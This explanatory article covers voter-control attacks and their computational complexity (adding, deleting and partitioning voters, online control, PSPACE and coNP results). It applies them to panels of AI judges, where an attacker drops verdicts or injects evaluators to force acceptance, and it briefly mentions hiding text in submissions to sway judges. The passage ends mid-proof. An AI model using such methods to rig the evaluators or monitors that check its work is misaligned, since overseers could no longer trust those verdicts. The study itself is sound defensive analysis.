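# Adding or deleting votes in sequential elections, and attacks on panels of AI judges

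## Elections, attackers and panels of AI judges

Voter control means changing an election's result by adding voters, deleting voters or dividing them into groups, without altering any individual ballot. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced the idea in 1992. It is now part of computational social choice, which treats voting and other collective decisions as computational problems. The field's central question about control is how much computation an attacker needs to find out whether an attack will work. If this takes more computation than is practical, the difficulty gives the election some protection.

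Software that evaluates AI output now often relies on votes too. Several language models assess the same piece of work, and a program combines their verdicts into one. Someone who can add a model to the panel, or keep one model's verdict from being counted, has much the same powers as the attacker described in 1992. But this person may not face the computational difficulties that theorists have proved, because those depend on the voting rule, the number of voters and what the attacker knows at each moment.

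### Elections and voter control

An election consists of a set of options (the literature mostly says candidates), a list of voters, a ballot from each voter, and a rule that turns the ballots into a winner or several tied winners. In most of the theory, a ballot ranks all the options. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. A majority requires over half of the first places. When there are two options and no tie, plurality and majority agree. Chen, Kaczmarek and colleagues give an example in *Control in Computational Social Choice* with 12 voters and four candidates. Candidate d wins under plurality without a majority, with five first places against three, three and one for the others. Under the Borda rule, where a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one, d only ties with candidate b at 19 points. Because the winner can depend on the rule,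 results about control always concern a particular rule.

In the theory, the attacker is called the chair. The chair decides which voters count, or how to group them, but cannot alter a ballot. Control is constructive when the chair wants a favoured option to win and destructive when the chair wants to stop a disliked one. The chair may add or delete only a limited number of voters, and this limit is called the budget, written k.

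*The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) illustrates deleting votes with a college faculty meeting. Members hand their paper ballots to the dean one at a time, and the dean passes them to an assistant who keeps the totals. A dishonest dean can read a ballot and pocket it, but can do this only a limited number of times before someone notices that the totals are short. In the formal problem, the chair, who corresponds to the dean, looks for at most k voters whose removal makes the favoured option win.

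An example of adding voters is a political candidate who goes from door to door. Some residents are already registered and will vote anyway. The candidate learns each unregistered resident's preferences and decides whether to persuade that person to register, but can persuade at most k people. In the formal problem, voters are either registered or unregistered, and the chair may register at most k of the unregistered ones.

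Partition needs no limit on how many voters the chair can add or delete, because the chair keeps every voter and only assigns each one to a group. Hemaspaandra and colleagues describe a university admissions office that splits a panel of professors into two committees. Each committee votes on all the applicants, and the whole panel then votes on the winners in a final round. A staff member who chats with each professor at the door before assigning them to a committee can try to help a particular applicant win.

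In all three stories, the voters arrive one at a time, and the chair must make an immediate, irrevocable decision about each one without knowing the later votes. This is called online control. The problem is to determine whether the chair can act now in a way that guarantees the goal whatever the remaining voters do, provided the chair also makes good decisions later. A real attacker might accept a 90% chance of success, but determining whether that is achievable is a different problem and may be an easier one.

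Attacks on elections fall into three families: control, bribery and manipulation. Faliszewski and Rothe (2016), in *Control and Bribery in Voting*, separate control, which changes the structure of the election, from bribery, in which the candidates and voters stay the same but an outsider pays voters to change their votes. In manipulation, one or more voters cast insincere ballots to get a better result than honest ones would give them. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, found settings in which manipulation is computationally easy and bribery is hard, so a proof about one kind of attack cannot be assumed to hold for another. Control is not always malicious, since a drive to get people to the polls is also control by adding voters.

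### How complexity theorists measure difficulty

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. In the chair's problem, the input is the options, the voters, the ballots so far and the budget. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm answers every instance within a number of steps given by a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or 5n³. Checking whether an option is the plurality winner is in P, since it only takes counting.

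The class NP corresponds to the question "is there a choice that works?" It contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster way, but checking a proposed group is easy because it has only 44,850 pairs. Deleting voters when all the ballots are known is also in NP, provided the election rule itself is easy to compute. The proof is the list of voters to delete, and a computer checks it by running the election without them.

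A coNP problem asks whether something holds in every case, so a counterexample is a short proof that the answer is "no". Suppose that ten voters have yet to vote and the chair asks whether the favoured option will win whatever they do. A single list of ten ballots under which it loses proves that the answer is "no". Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of an NP problem gives a coNP problem, but the new problem may not have short proofs for "yes". For example, one group of 300 friends proves that such a group exists, but nobody has found a comparably short proof that there is none. It is not known whether every coNP problem is also in NP (O'Connor, 2023, *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*).

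PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Lecture notes from the University of Washington explain that memory, unlike time, can be reused: a program can try one possibility, wipe its workspace and try the next. A program can use this method to decide whether a player can win a game whatever the opponent does. If the game lasts at most polynomially many moves, the program can explore it branch by branch, storing only the current branch. Online control is a game of this sort. The chair keeps or deletes the current voter, the next voter casts any ballot, and the chair decides again. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that, for certain voting rules, the chair's problem is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

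"As hard as anything in PSPACE" has an exact meaning, which rests on reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Take the Facebook problem, and swap friends and strangers throughout the network. A group of 300 mutual friends becomes a group of 300 mutual strangers, so anyone with a fast method for finding groups of strangers also has one for finding groups of friends. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class itself. To show that an election problem is hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard into it, and not the other way round. The usual starting points are questions about logical formulas built from true-or-false variables:

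| Class | Question | Standard complete problem |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Is there a choice that works? | Can some assignment of true and false make the formula true? (satisfiability, or SAT) |
| coNP | Does it hold in every case? | Does every assignment make the formula true? (tautology) |
| PSPACE | Does the player who moves first have a winning strategy? | Is a formula true when "there is" and "for all" alternate over its variables? (quantified Boolean formulas, or QBF) |

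Hardness in this sense is weaker protection than it sounds, because it describes how the chair's task grows as elections grow without limit. We can infer little from it about an election with a dozen voters. A chair who wants to delete 10 of 20 voters has 184,756 sets to choose from, and a laptop can try them all. With 50 of 100 voters, there are about 10²⁹ sets.

The hardness result is also about the worst case. A problem is hard if every fast algorithm fails on some instances, and those instances may be strange ones that no attacker will ever meet. Hemaspaandra and colleagues acknowledge that heuristics might do well on some distributions of votes. They also cite a result that, under a standard assumption, no fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem can keep its number of errors below a certain nearly exponential level. I would not rely on that limit much, because the number of possible inputs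 is exponential too, so a heuristic can make more errors than that and still almost always be right. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), Fortnow writes that algorithms for problems like SAT have become so good that people rarely run into an unsolvable instance unless they look for one.

Finally, the hardness depends on P being different from the larger classes. P lies inside NP and coNP, and both of these lie inside PSPACE, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists proving that such classes differ as an open problem. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. AI systems had by then proved an algebraic counterpart, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, but that proof does not settle the original question. Even if P and NP differ, a problem that cannot be solved in polynomial time may not require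 exponential time. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), again by Fortnow, mentions a new algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that SAT takes exponential time. Fortnow does not expect the algorithm ever to beat the SAT solvers already in use.

### Panels of AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that assesses a piece of work using the instructions and criteria it is given. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judges that score one item, those that compare two and those that rank a longer list. Developers use AI judges to compare models, filter training data, monitor AI agents and check reasoning.

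A single AI judge has biases, including a bias toward its own output. To reduce them, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a Panel of LLM Evaluators. Three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) each judged every answer independently. The panel voted on whether answers were correct or incorrect, but it averaged scores from 1 to 5 because three judges often produced no clear majority. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human annotators was 0.763 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4 alone, then the usual choice of judge, reached 0.627, and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run.

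That comparison somewhat overstates the panel's advantage. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.725, and on another of the three question sets Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. The panel scored close to the best judge on all three sets, which is a good reason to use a panel when nobody knows in advance which judge will be best.

Those models are long out of date, but the design is still used. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, put the size of such panels at 3 to 13 judges and tested 13 themselves. Research panels can be larger, as the title of *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) indicates. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a panel of just three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, that made over 10,000 assessments of other models' diagnoses, far more than human experts could have supplied.

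That medical panel averaged its scores, so it is not strictly an election, but a panel that votes to accept or reject is. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees that review AI-written database queries and accept one only when every judge agrees. Requiring unanimity suits cases where a wrong acceptance would be harmful, but it also lets a single hostile judge block any query.

### Nine judges in sequence

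Most of what follows uses one small example. Nine AI judges review a submission, such as a code change or a paper, and vote one after another to accept or reject it. The pipeline accepts the submission if it has counted more accepts than rejects, so a tie is a rejection. An attacker wants the submission accepted and sees each verdict as it arrives.

| Election model | Nine-judge panel |
|---|---|
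| Options | Accept and reject |
| Voter | An AI judge |
| Ballot | That judge's verdict |
| Rule | Majority of the counted verdicts, with ties rejected |
| Chair | The attacker, who can drop verdicts or inject evaluators |
| Budget k | How many verdicts the attacker can drop, or evaluators the attacker can inject, before someone notices |
| Goal | Acceptance, which makes this constructive control |

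Suppose that four judges vote to accept a submission, five vote to reject it, and a tie counts as a rejection. An attacker who can delete votes has to remove two rejections, because removing one only gives 4–4. An attacker who can add judges has to add two who vote to accept, because adding one only gives 5–5. An attacker who can change votes has to change only one, which gives 5–4. Changing votes is bribery rather than control, and hiding text in the submission to sway the judges is also closer to bribery.

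The tie rule matters in a panel this small. Hemaspaandra and colleagues count a tie as a success for the chair, so under their rule dropping a single rejection would have been enough. Anyone who applies a result from the theory to a real pipeline has to check the tie rule first.

The attacker in that calculation already knew all nine verdicts. Now suppose that eight are in, the count is 4–4, and the attacker can still drop one. If the ninth judge accepts, the submission passes 5–4. If the ninth judge rejects, the attacker can drop that verdict, but the submission still fails because the count is tied. So the attacker may well win but isn't guaranteed to. At 5–3, the attacker would be guaranteed to win even without being able to drop any verdicts, since the worst possible result is 5–4.

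Working this out in advance for the whole panel of nine is easy. Each judge votes one of two ways and the attacker keeps or drops the verdict, so the review can unfold in at most 4⁹ = 262,144 ways, which a laptop can check in moments. With 100 judges, the same search would have about 10⁶⁰ branches, so the attacker would need a shortcut. Whether one exists depends on the voting rule. The count also includes every combination of votes, though AI judges often make the same mistakes.

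## Voter control when every vote is known in advance

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, the first draft of their 1992 paper, assumed that the chair knows all the voters' preferences and that everyone votes sincerely. They did not think this was realistic, but they wanted to give the chair every advantage, so that any problem that was still hard would also be hard for a chair who knew less. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, point out that the assumption weakens results showing that control is easy, because a fast algorithm that reads all the ballots may be useless to a chair who cannot see them.

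Some chairs know all or nearly all of the votes in advance. Faliszewski and colleagues mention polls, door-to-door canvassing, small departments where everyone knows everyone's opinion, and chairs who collect the ballots themselves. An attacker could come close to knowing an AI panel's votes by running the same models on the submission beforehand, though a model's verdict can change from one run to the next.

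### The three problems

In each problem, the input includes a set of candidates and the chair's favourite among them, here called w.

| Type of control | Rest of the input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | Registered voters V, unregistered voters V′, and a budget k no larger than the number of unregistered voters | Can the chair make w win by registering at most k voters from V′? |
| Deleting voters | Voters V, and a budget k no larger than the number of voters | Can the chair make w win by removing at most k voters from V? |
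| Partition of voters | Voters V | Can the chair split V into two groups so that w wins when all of V votes on the two groups' winners? |

Bartholdi and colleagues asked about registering exactly k voters. Later papers allow k or fewer, which makes more sense because the chair has no reason to use up the whole budget. In the original problems, w must also win alone. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) defines every problem twice, once for an outright win and once for a win that may be shared. The stricter version applies to the panel of nine judges, since a tie there is a rejection.

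Bartholdi and colleagues also defined terms for how well a voting rule withstands control. A rule is immune to a type of control if the chair can never use it to turn w from a loser into the winner, and susceptible otherwise. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the chair can succeed, and resistant if that problem is NP-hard.

The Condorcet rule elects the candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, and elects nobody if there is no such candidate. It is immune to control by adding candidates, because a candidate who loses to one rival will still lose to that rival however many others enter. A resistant rule, meaning one for which control is NP-hard, can still be easy to control in some elections, because NP-hardness is about the worst case.

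### Which rules are hard to control

The next table gives the results for adding and deleting voters. Chen and colleagues collected the results for the first four rules. The approval results come from *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005), which introduced destructive control.

| Rule | Adding, constructive | Adding, destructive | Deleting, constructive | Deleting, destructive |
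|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Borda | Resistant | Vulnerable | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Condorcet | Resistant | Vulnerable | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Schulze | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant |
| Approval | Resistant | Vulnerable | Resistant | Vulnerable |

Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The Schulze rule compares candidates through chains of head-to-head victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and a candidate wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

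Plurality is easy to control because the chair only has to count votes. In the 12-voter election from the previous section, d has five first places, b and c have three each, and a has one. To make b win by adding voters, the chair needs three new voters who rank b first. To make b win by deleting voters, the chair must remove three of d's supporters and one of c's, which leaves b with three votes, c and d with two each, and a with one. In general, to make w win by deleting voters, the chair must delete n + 1 supporters of each rival that is n ≥ 0 votes ahead of w. The attack works if w has at least one vote and the total number of deletions is within the budget.

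Under the Condorcet rule, a voter's whole ranking matters, not just their first choice. A new voter might help w against one rival and hurt it against another, and a second voter might help and hurt it against different rivals, so the chair cannot simply sort voters into good and bad. This problem disappears with only two candidates, because plurality, Borda, Condorcet and Schulze all become majority voting.

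Stopping a candidate is often easier than electing one, because the chair only has to put one rival ahead of the candidate, rather than put the candidate ahead of every rival at once. The chair can therefore consider the rivals one at a time. Suppose the chair wants to stop a candidate from winning a Borda election by deleting k voters. For a given rival, each ballot adds a fixed amount to the gap between the two candidates' scores. The chair finds the k ballots that most favor the candidate over this rival, checks whether deleting them is enough, and if not, tries the next rival. With 20 candidates this takes at most 19 checks. The method fails for Schulze, where the comparison between two candidates can depend on contests among all the others.

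Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a more general reason. If a rule always elects somebody, a chair who wants to stop a candidate can run the constructive test on each of the others, counting a shared win as a success. Destructive control is therefore never much harder than this version of constructive control.

### A hardness proof for approval voting

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that approval voting is resistant to adding voters by using a puzzle called Exact Cover by Three-Sets. The puzzle consists of some elements, whose number is a multiple of three, and a list of three-element sets. The task is to decide whether one can choose sets from the list so that each element is in exactly one of them. If the elements are the numbers 1 to 6, then {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} solve the puzzle, but {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} do not, because 3 appears twice and 6 is missing.

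The puzzle is NP-complete, so it is enough to show how to turn any such puzzle into an election that the chair can control exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With six elements, the election looks like this:

- There are seven candidates: the numbers 1 to 6, and w.
- One registered voter approves all six numbers but not w.
- For each set on the list, one unregistered voter approves w and the three numbers in the set.
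- The chair may add at most two voters, and a tie for first place counts as a win.

The original proof requires an outright win and has one registered voter fewer, but is otherwise the same. These are the approvals before and after the chair adds two different pairs of voters:

| Candidate | Before | After adding {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} | After adding {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 2 | 2 |
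| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first pair produces a seven-way tie, so the chair succeeds. With the second pair, candidate 3 beats w by three approvals to two. All the unregistered voters support w, but each also supports three of w's rivals, so the chair has to find supporters whose other choices do not overlap.

The chair can succeed only by adding voters whose sets solve the puzzle. If the chair adds one voter, w has one approval and three of the numbers have two, so the chair must add two voters. That gives w two approvals, so the chair succeeds only if no number gains more than one. Together, the two new voters give the numbers six approvals. Since there are six numbers, each must gain exactly one, which means that the two sets contain every number exactly once.

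The same argument works for 3k elements, with k − 1 registered voters and a budget of k. Writing down the election takes little time, so the translation counts as a reduction and the chair's problem is NP-hard. With 30 elements and 100 sets, the election has 31 candidates, and the chair chooses 10 voters out of 100, from about 17 trillion possible combinations. The proof depends on having many candidates because every element becomes one.

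### Judges who answer linked questions

Many AI judges fill in a rubric instead of giving a single verdict, and the items may depend on each other. Suppose three judges each decide whether some code is correct, whether it is secure and whether to accept it. Each judge accepts the code only if it finds the code both correct and secure.

| | Correct? | Secure? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
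| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. Selker (2021), in *Voting and Judgment Aggregation*, traces this paradox to a 1986 article by Kornhauser and Sager about a court of three judges. Judgment aggregation is the study of rules for combining answers to linked questions. Premise-based rules take a vote only on the basic questions and derive the other answers from the results. Under such a rule, this panel accepts the code.

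Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues extended control to this setting in *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*. When the chair can add judges, the input is the questions, the present judges' answers, those of the judges who could be added, a budget k, and the answers the chair wants, which need not cover every question. The problem is to determine whether adding at most k judges can reduce the number of questions on which the panel disagrees with the chair. A stricter version requires the panel to give all the answers the chair wants. The problems for deleting judges are analogous, and in other problems the chair replaces up to k judges with the same number of new ones. Their examples come from the law. Parties to an international arbitration may appoint extra arbitrators in the hope that one will be sympathetic, and lawyers in American jury trials can remove a limited number of potential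 jurors without giving a reason.

Deleting a judge who agrees with the attacker can help the attacker here. Suppose the attacker wants the code rejected and can drop one judge, and a "yes" on a basic question needs more than half the votes. Dropping judge A works, as expected. But dropping judge B also works, even though B wanted to reject the code. Without B, the vote on correctness is tied at 1–1, so the panel no longer finds the code correct. An attacker who looked only at the final verdicts would miss this.

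Selker proved that most of the control problems in the thesis are NP-complete for premise-based rules that require a fixed share or number of the judges to agree. As with approval voting, the problems are hard only when the instance is large. With only two basic questions, there are four kinds of judge, and an attacker can quickly try every combination of how many of each kind to add or delete. The proofs would apply only to a rubric with many basic questions.

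### Does hardness protect elections?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) first suggested that computational hardness might protect a vote in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, which concerns voters who cast insincere ballots. In their later paper on control, they argue that if a control problem is NP-complete, there is apparently no recipe for spotting opportunities, and the chair has to sift through an exponential number of possibilities. They thought this might protect even small committees if the chair worked with pencil and paper. That last argument no longer helps against someone attacking a software pipeline, because the attacker has a computer.

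The main objection is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Bartholdi and colleagues raised it themselves. They wrote that they could not conclude that typical elections are hard to control, because nobody knows what a typical election is. Researchers have made little progress on this since. In 2025, Chen and colleagues still described hardness on typical instances as something researchers need to learn more about.

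One reply is that there is a limit on how rarely a heuristic (a fast method that is sometimes wrong) can err on an NP-hard problem. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) presents the theorems behind this limit. If a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem makes at most polynomially many errors on inputs of each length, then P = NP. Even if the number of errors on inputs of length n is subexponential, meaning that it eventually stays below 2 to the power n^ε for every positive ε, the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP, and each higher level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for all". A collapse would mean that all the classes above some level are the same, which most complexity theorists think is very unlikely.

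Hemaspaandra and Williams describe a trick that shows how little this protects elections. The trick attaches a long string of 1s to every input of any hard problem. Almost all strings of a given length are then not valid inputs, so a program that always answers "no" is almost always right. The problem is still NP-complete, yet the program can make as few as 2 to the power √n errors on inputs of length n. For inputs of 10,000 bits, that is about 10³⁰ errors among roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ strings. Such a program is useless, but a useful heuristic could make as many errors without ever failing on an election that someone actually holds.

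A chair may also succeed without the smallest possible attack. In the election with six numbers, suppose the only unregistered voters are those for {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {1,5,6}. Any two of these sets overlap, so no pair of voters makes w win. Adding all three gives w three approvals, and no number has more than three, so a chair with a budget of three would succeed.

Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026) studied adding and deleting voters under approval voting in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*. They proved that if an attack can succeed, a fast algorithm can always find a successful set of voters to add or delete whose size is within a factor of order log n of the minimum, where n is the size of the input. They also proved that these problems are as hard as any that fast algorithms can approximate this well, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a constant factor of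 the minimum unless P = NP.

A new voter who approves w gains w a point on every rival they do not approve and changes nothing against the others, so adding such a voter never hurts w. The chair must therefore add enough of these voters to make up w's deficit against each rival. This is a covering problem, and Bui and colleagues used known algorithms for such problems. Under the Condorcet rule, a new voter can hurt w as well as help, and the problems of adding and deleting voters have no approximation of this kind unless P = NP.

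How much the approval result helps an attacker depends on how large an attack they can carry out. Suppose the smallest successful attack needs ten votes and the algorithm finds one that needs forty. Someone who can inject hundreds of evaluators can still use it, but not someone whom the operators would catch after twelve. The guarantee is for the worst case, though, and the algorithm may do much better on an ordinary election.

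Integer programming is probably a bigger threat to the idea of protection. An integer program asks for the whole numbers that make some total as large as possible while satisfying a list of linear conditions. To delete as few voters as possible under approval voting, the chair gives each voter v a variable x(v), which is 1 if the voter stays and 0 if the chair deletes them. Let a(v,c) be 1 if voter v approves candidate c and 0 otherwise. The program is then:

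- Maximise the sum of x(v) over all voters.
- For every rival c, the sum of x(v) × (a(v,w) − a(v,c)) over all voters must be at least 1.

The conditions ensure that w finishes at least one approval ahead of every rival. Solving integer programs is itself NP-hard in general, but commercial solvers have become very good at it. Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2018), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, wrote programs like this for the hard cases of deleting voters or candidates under several rules, including approval and Condorcet. They ran them on elections from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, using the standard solver CPLEX on an ordinary personal computer. In every test election, the solver found the best possible attack quite quickly.

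This does not prove that every election is easy, and someone could presumably build one from a hard exact-cover puzzle that the solver could not handle. But the people who run an election do not choose the ballots, so they cannot ensure that it is hard. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, accepts that such experiments have weakened the case for complexity as a barrier, and defends the theory as groundwork for understanding the problems. Faliszewski and colleagues likewise call NP-hardness only a first step towards security. When the votes are known, a proof of vulnerability comes with an algorithm that the attacker can use, but a proof of resistance seems to be weak evidence that the election is safe.

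Both the approximation algorithm and the integer program need the complete list of ballots before they can start. A chair who must keep or delete each ballot as it arrives cannot write down the integer program, because many of the numbers in it are votes nobody has cast yet.

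## Deleting and adding voters when votes arrive one at a time

When Hemaspaandra and colleagues wrote their 2012 paper on online control, they knew of no earlier study of control in which the chair had to act before seeing all the votes. They took their approach from the study of online algorithms, which must respond to each piece of input before the next one arrives. Computer scientists often grade an online algorithm by the ratio of its result to the best possible result in hindsight. That doesn't work well here because ranked ballots give no numbers to compare, so they asked instead what the chair can guarantee.

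### The chair's position

An instance of the online problem describes the election at the moment when the chair must decide about one voter. For deleting voters, it contains:

- the candidates, the chair's ranking of them, and a cutoff candidate d
- the earlier voters, with their ballots and a flag on each voter the chair has deleted
- the current voter and their ballot
- the names of the future voters, in the order in which they will vote
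- the budget k, which covers the whole election, including deletions already made

In constructive control, the chair wants d, or someone the chair ranks above d, to be among the winners. In destructive control, the chair wants neither d nor anyone ranked below d to be among the winners. Using d as a cutoff is useful because the chair can sometimes guarantee that one of several candidates wins, but not which one. Suppose that in a plurality election a and b have five votes each, c has one, and two voters are still to come. Then c cannot win, so a or b must, but either could still lose to the other.

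Here is a position from the panel of nine judges. The attacker wants the submission accepted and has a budget of two.

| Judges | Verdicts | Dropped? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 and 5 | Accept | No |
| 2 | Reject | Yes |
| 6 (current) | Reject | To be decided |
| 7, 8 and 9 | Unknown | To be decided |

If the attacker drops judge 6's verdict, the count stays at 4–0 and the budget is used up. The submission is then guaranteed to pass, because the count would be 4–3 even if the last three judges all rejected it.

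In general, the chair must determine whether some action now can guarantee the goal whatever ballots come later, given that the chair can choose a new action after seeing each ballot. This question alternates between "there is an action" and "for every next ballot" until the last voter. When the chair knows all the votes, only the "there is an action" parts remain, and they merge into one question about which voters to delete.

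The problem for adding voters is similar, except that each voter also has a flag showing whether they are registered, and the chair decides only whether to add the unregistered ones.

### Why the problem is in PSPACE

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that the chair's problem is in PSPACE under every voting rule whose winners are easy to compute. A program can solve it by exploring the possible continuations one at a time and reusing its memory. With 20 candidates and 100 voters remaining, the program would take far too long to finish, because each voter has 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible ballots. But one complete continuation consists of only 100 ballots and 100 decisions, which fit in under two kilobytes.

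The formal proof uses alternating Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can branch in two ways. At an existential step, the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at a universal step, only if all of them do. The chair's decisions become existential steps, and the future ballots become universal ones. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that the problems such machines solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. The formal proof also covers voting rules under which finding the winners is as hard as a problem in PSPACE.

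### An election that contains a formula

PSPACE is therefore the most that online control can require under any rule whose winners are easy to compute. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also proved that some rules require this much, even with only two candidates. They did this by inventing a rule under which holding an election amounts to evaluating a logical formula. The votes are counted as follows:

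1. Take the candidate whose name comes first alphabetically, and read the name as a formula with variables x₁, x₂ and so on, up to some even number.
2. Put the remaining voters in alphabetical order. The first voter sets x₁, the second sets x₂, and so on.
3. A voter in an odd position sets a variable by their name, which must end in 00 (false) or 01 (true).
4. A voter in an even position must have a name ending in 10 or 11, and sets a variable by their ballot. If the candidates are a and b, in alphabetical order, ranking b first means true and ranking a first means false.
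5. If the formula is true, all the candidates win. If it is false, or if any of these requirements is not met, nobody wins.

Computing the winners is easy, because evaluating a formula is easy once every variable has a value.

The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into elections under this rule. A formula with two variables becomes an election with three voters, named 1-00, 2-01 and 3-10, who vote in that order. The chair may delete one of them. If the chair deletes nobody or deletes 3-10, then 2-01 stays in second place, where the rule requires a name ending in 10 or 11, so nobody wins. So the chair must delete one of the first two voters. Deleting 1-00 makes x₁ true, and deleting 2-01 makes it false. The third voter then sets x₂.

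The next table shows what happens with two different formulas. "Win" means that all the candidates win, which is what the chair wants.

| Chair deletes | x₁ | Third voter ranks first | x₂ | Formula "x₁ or x₂" | Formula "x₁ equals x₂" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-00 | True | b | True | Win | Win |
| 1-00 | True | a | False | Win | Lose |
| 2-01 | False | b | True | Win | Lose |
| 2-01 | False | a | False | Lose | Win |

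The chair can guarantee success for the formula "x₁ or x₂" by deleting 1-00, but cannot guarantee it for "x₁ equals x₂", because the third voter can always make x₂ differ from x₁. A chair who knew the third ballot in advance could succeed with either formula.

Longer formulas work the same way, with three voters for every two variables and one deletion for each group of three. For example, the formula "x₂ equals x₃, or x₄ is true" needs six voters and two deletions. The chair can wait to choose x₃ until the third voter has set x₂, and then make the two equal. If the third voter makes x₂ true, the chair deletes 4-00, which makes x₃ true as well. If not, the chair deletes 5-01. Choosing x₃ in advance would not be safe, because the third voter could make x₂ different and the sixth could make x₄ false.

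So the chair can guarantee success exactly when there is a value of x₁ such that, for every value of x₂, there is a value of x₃ such that, for every value of x₄, and so on, the formula is true. Deciding whether this holds is QBF, the standard PSPACE-complete problem, so the chair's problem under this rule is PSPACE-complete too.

If the chair knew all the ballots, the problem under the same rule would only be NP-complete. The ballots would fix the even variables, and the chair would look for values of the odd ones that make the formula true, which is SAT. In the online problem, the chair needs a plan that covers every possible sequence of ballots. With 100 variables, the chair's last choice, x₉₉, can depend on 49 earlier ballots, which have 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) possible combinations.

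### Adding voters and destructive control

The rule stays the same for adding voters. Only the voters whose names end in 10 are registered. In the two-variable election, the chair can add 1-00 to make x₁ false or 2-01 to make it true. The budget is half the number of variables, so the chair has to add exactly one voter from each pair to have enough.

For destructive control, Hemaspaandra and colleagues changed the last step of the rule so that nobody wins if the formula is true and everybody wins otherwise. A chair who wants to stop a candidate then has to make the formula true, and the rest of the proof still applies.

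The usual shortcut for destructive control, putting one rival ahead of the disliked candidate, doesn't help here, because all the candidates win or lose together.

### A constant budget

The proof works only if the budget grows with the number of voters. If the budget is bounded by a constant, the problem drops from PSPACE to coNP under every rule whose winners are easy to compute. Limiting the number of candidates to two does not have this effect.

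A problem is in coNP if every "no" has a short proof. To prove that the chair has no guarantee, one can give a plan for the future voters that defeats everything the chair might do. The plan needs a list of ballots for each set of voters the chair could delete. Two lists must be identical up to the point where the chair's actions first differ, because voters cannot react to deletions that haven't happened yet. The number of lists depends heavily on the budget. With 100 voters left for the chair to decide about, it is:

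| Deletions left | Lists of ballots in the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 10 | About 2 × 10¹³ |
| 50 | About 7 × 10²⁹ |

For any constant k, the number of lists grows no faster than a polynomial of degree k in the number of voters, so the proof counts as short. If the budget is half the number of voters, the plan grows exponentially.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved this as a general theorem about alternating machines. Suppose each existential step is a yes-or-no guess, and the machine never accepts after more than k "yes" guesses. For any constant k, the problems such machines solve in polynomial time are exactly those in coNP. In an election, a "yes" means deleting or adding the current voter.

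The proof is by induction on k. If k is zero, the machine must always guess "no", so only the universal steps matter. It accepts if every possible future ends in an accepting state, which is a coNP question.

Now suppose the theorem holds for k − 1. To show that the chair has no guarantee with k deletions, one gives:

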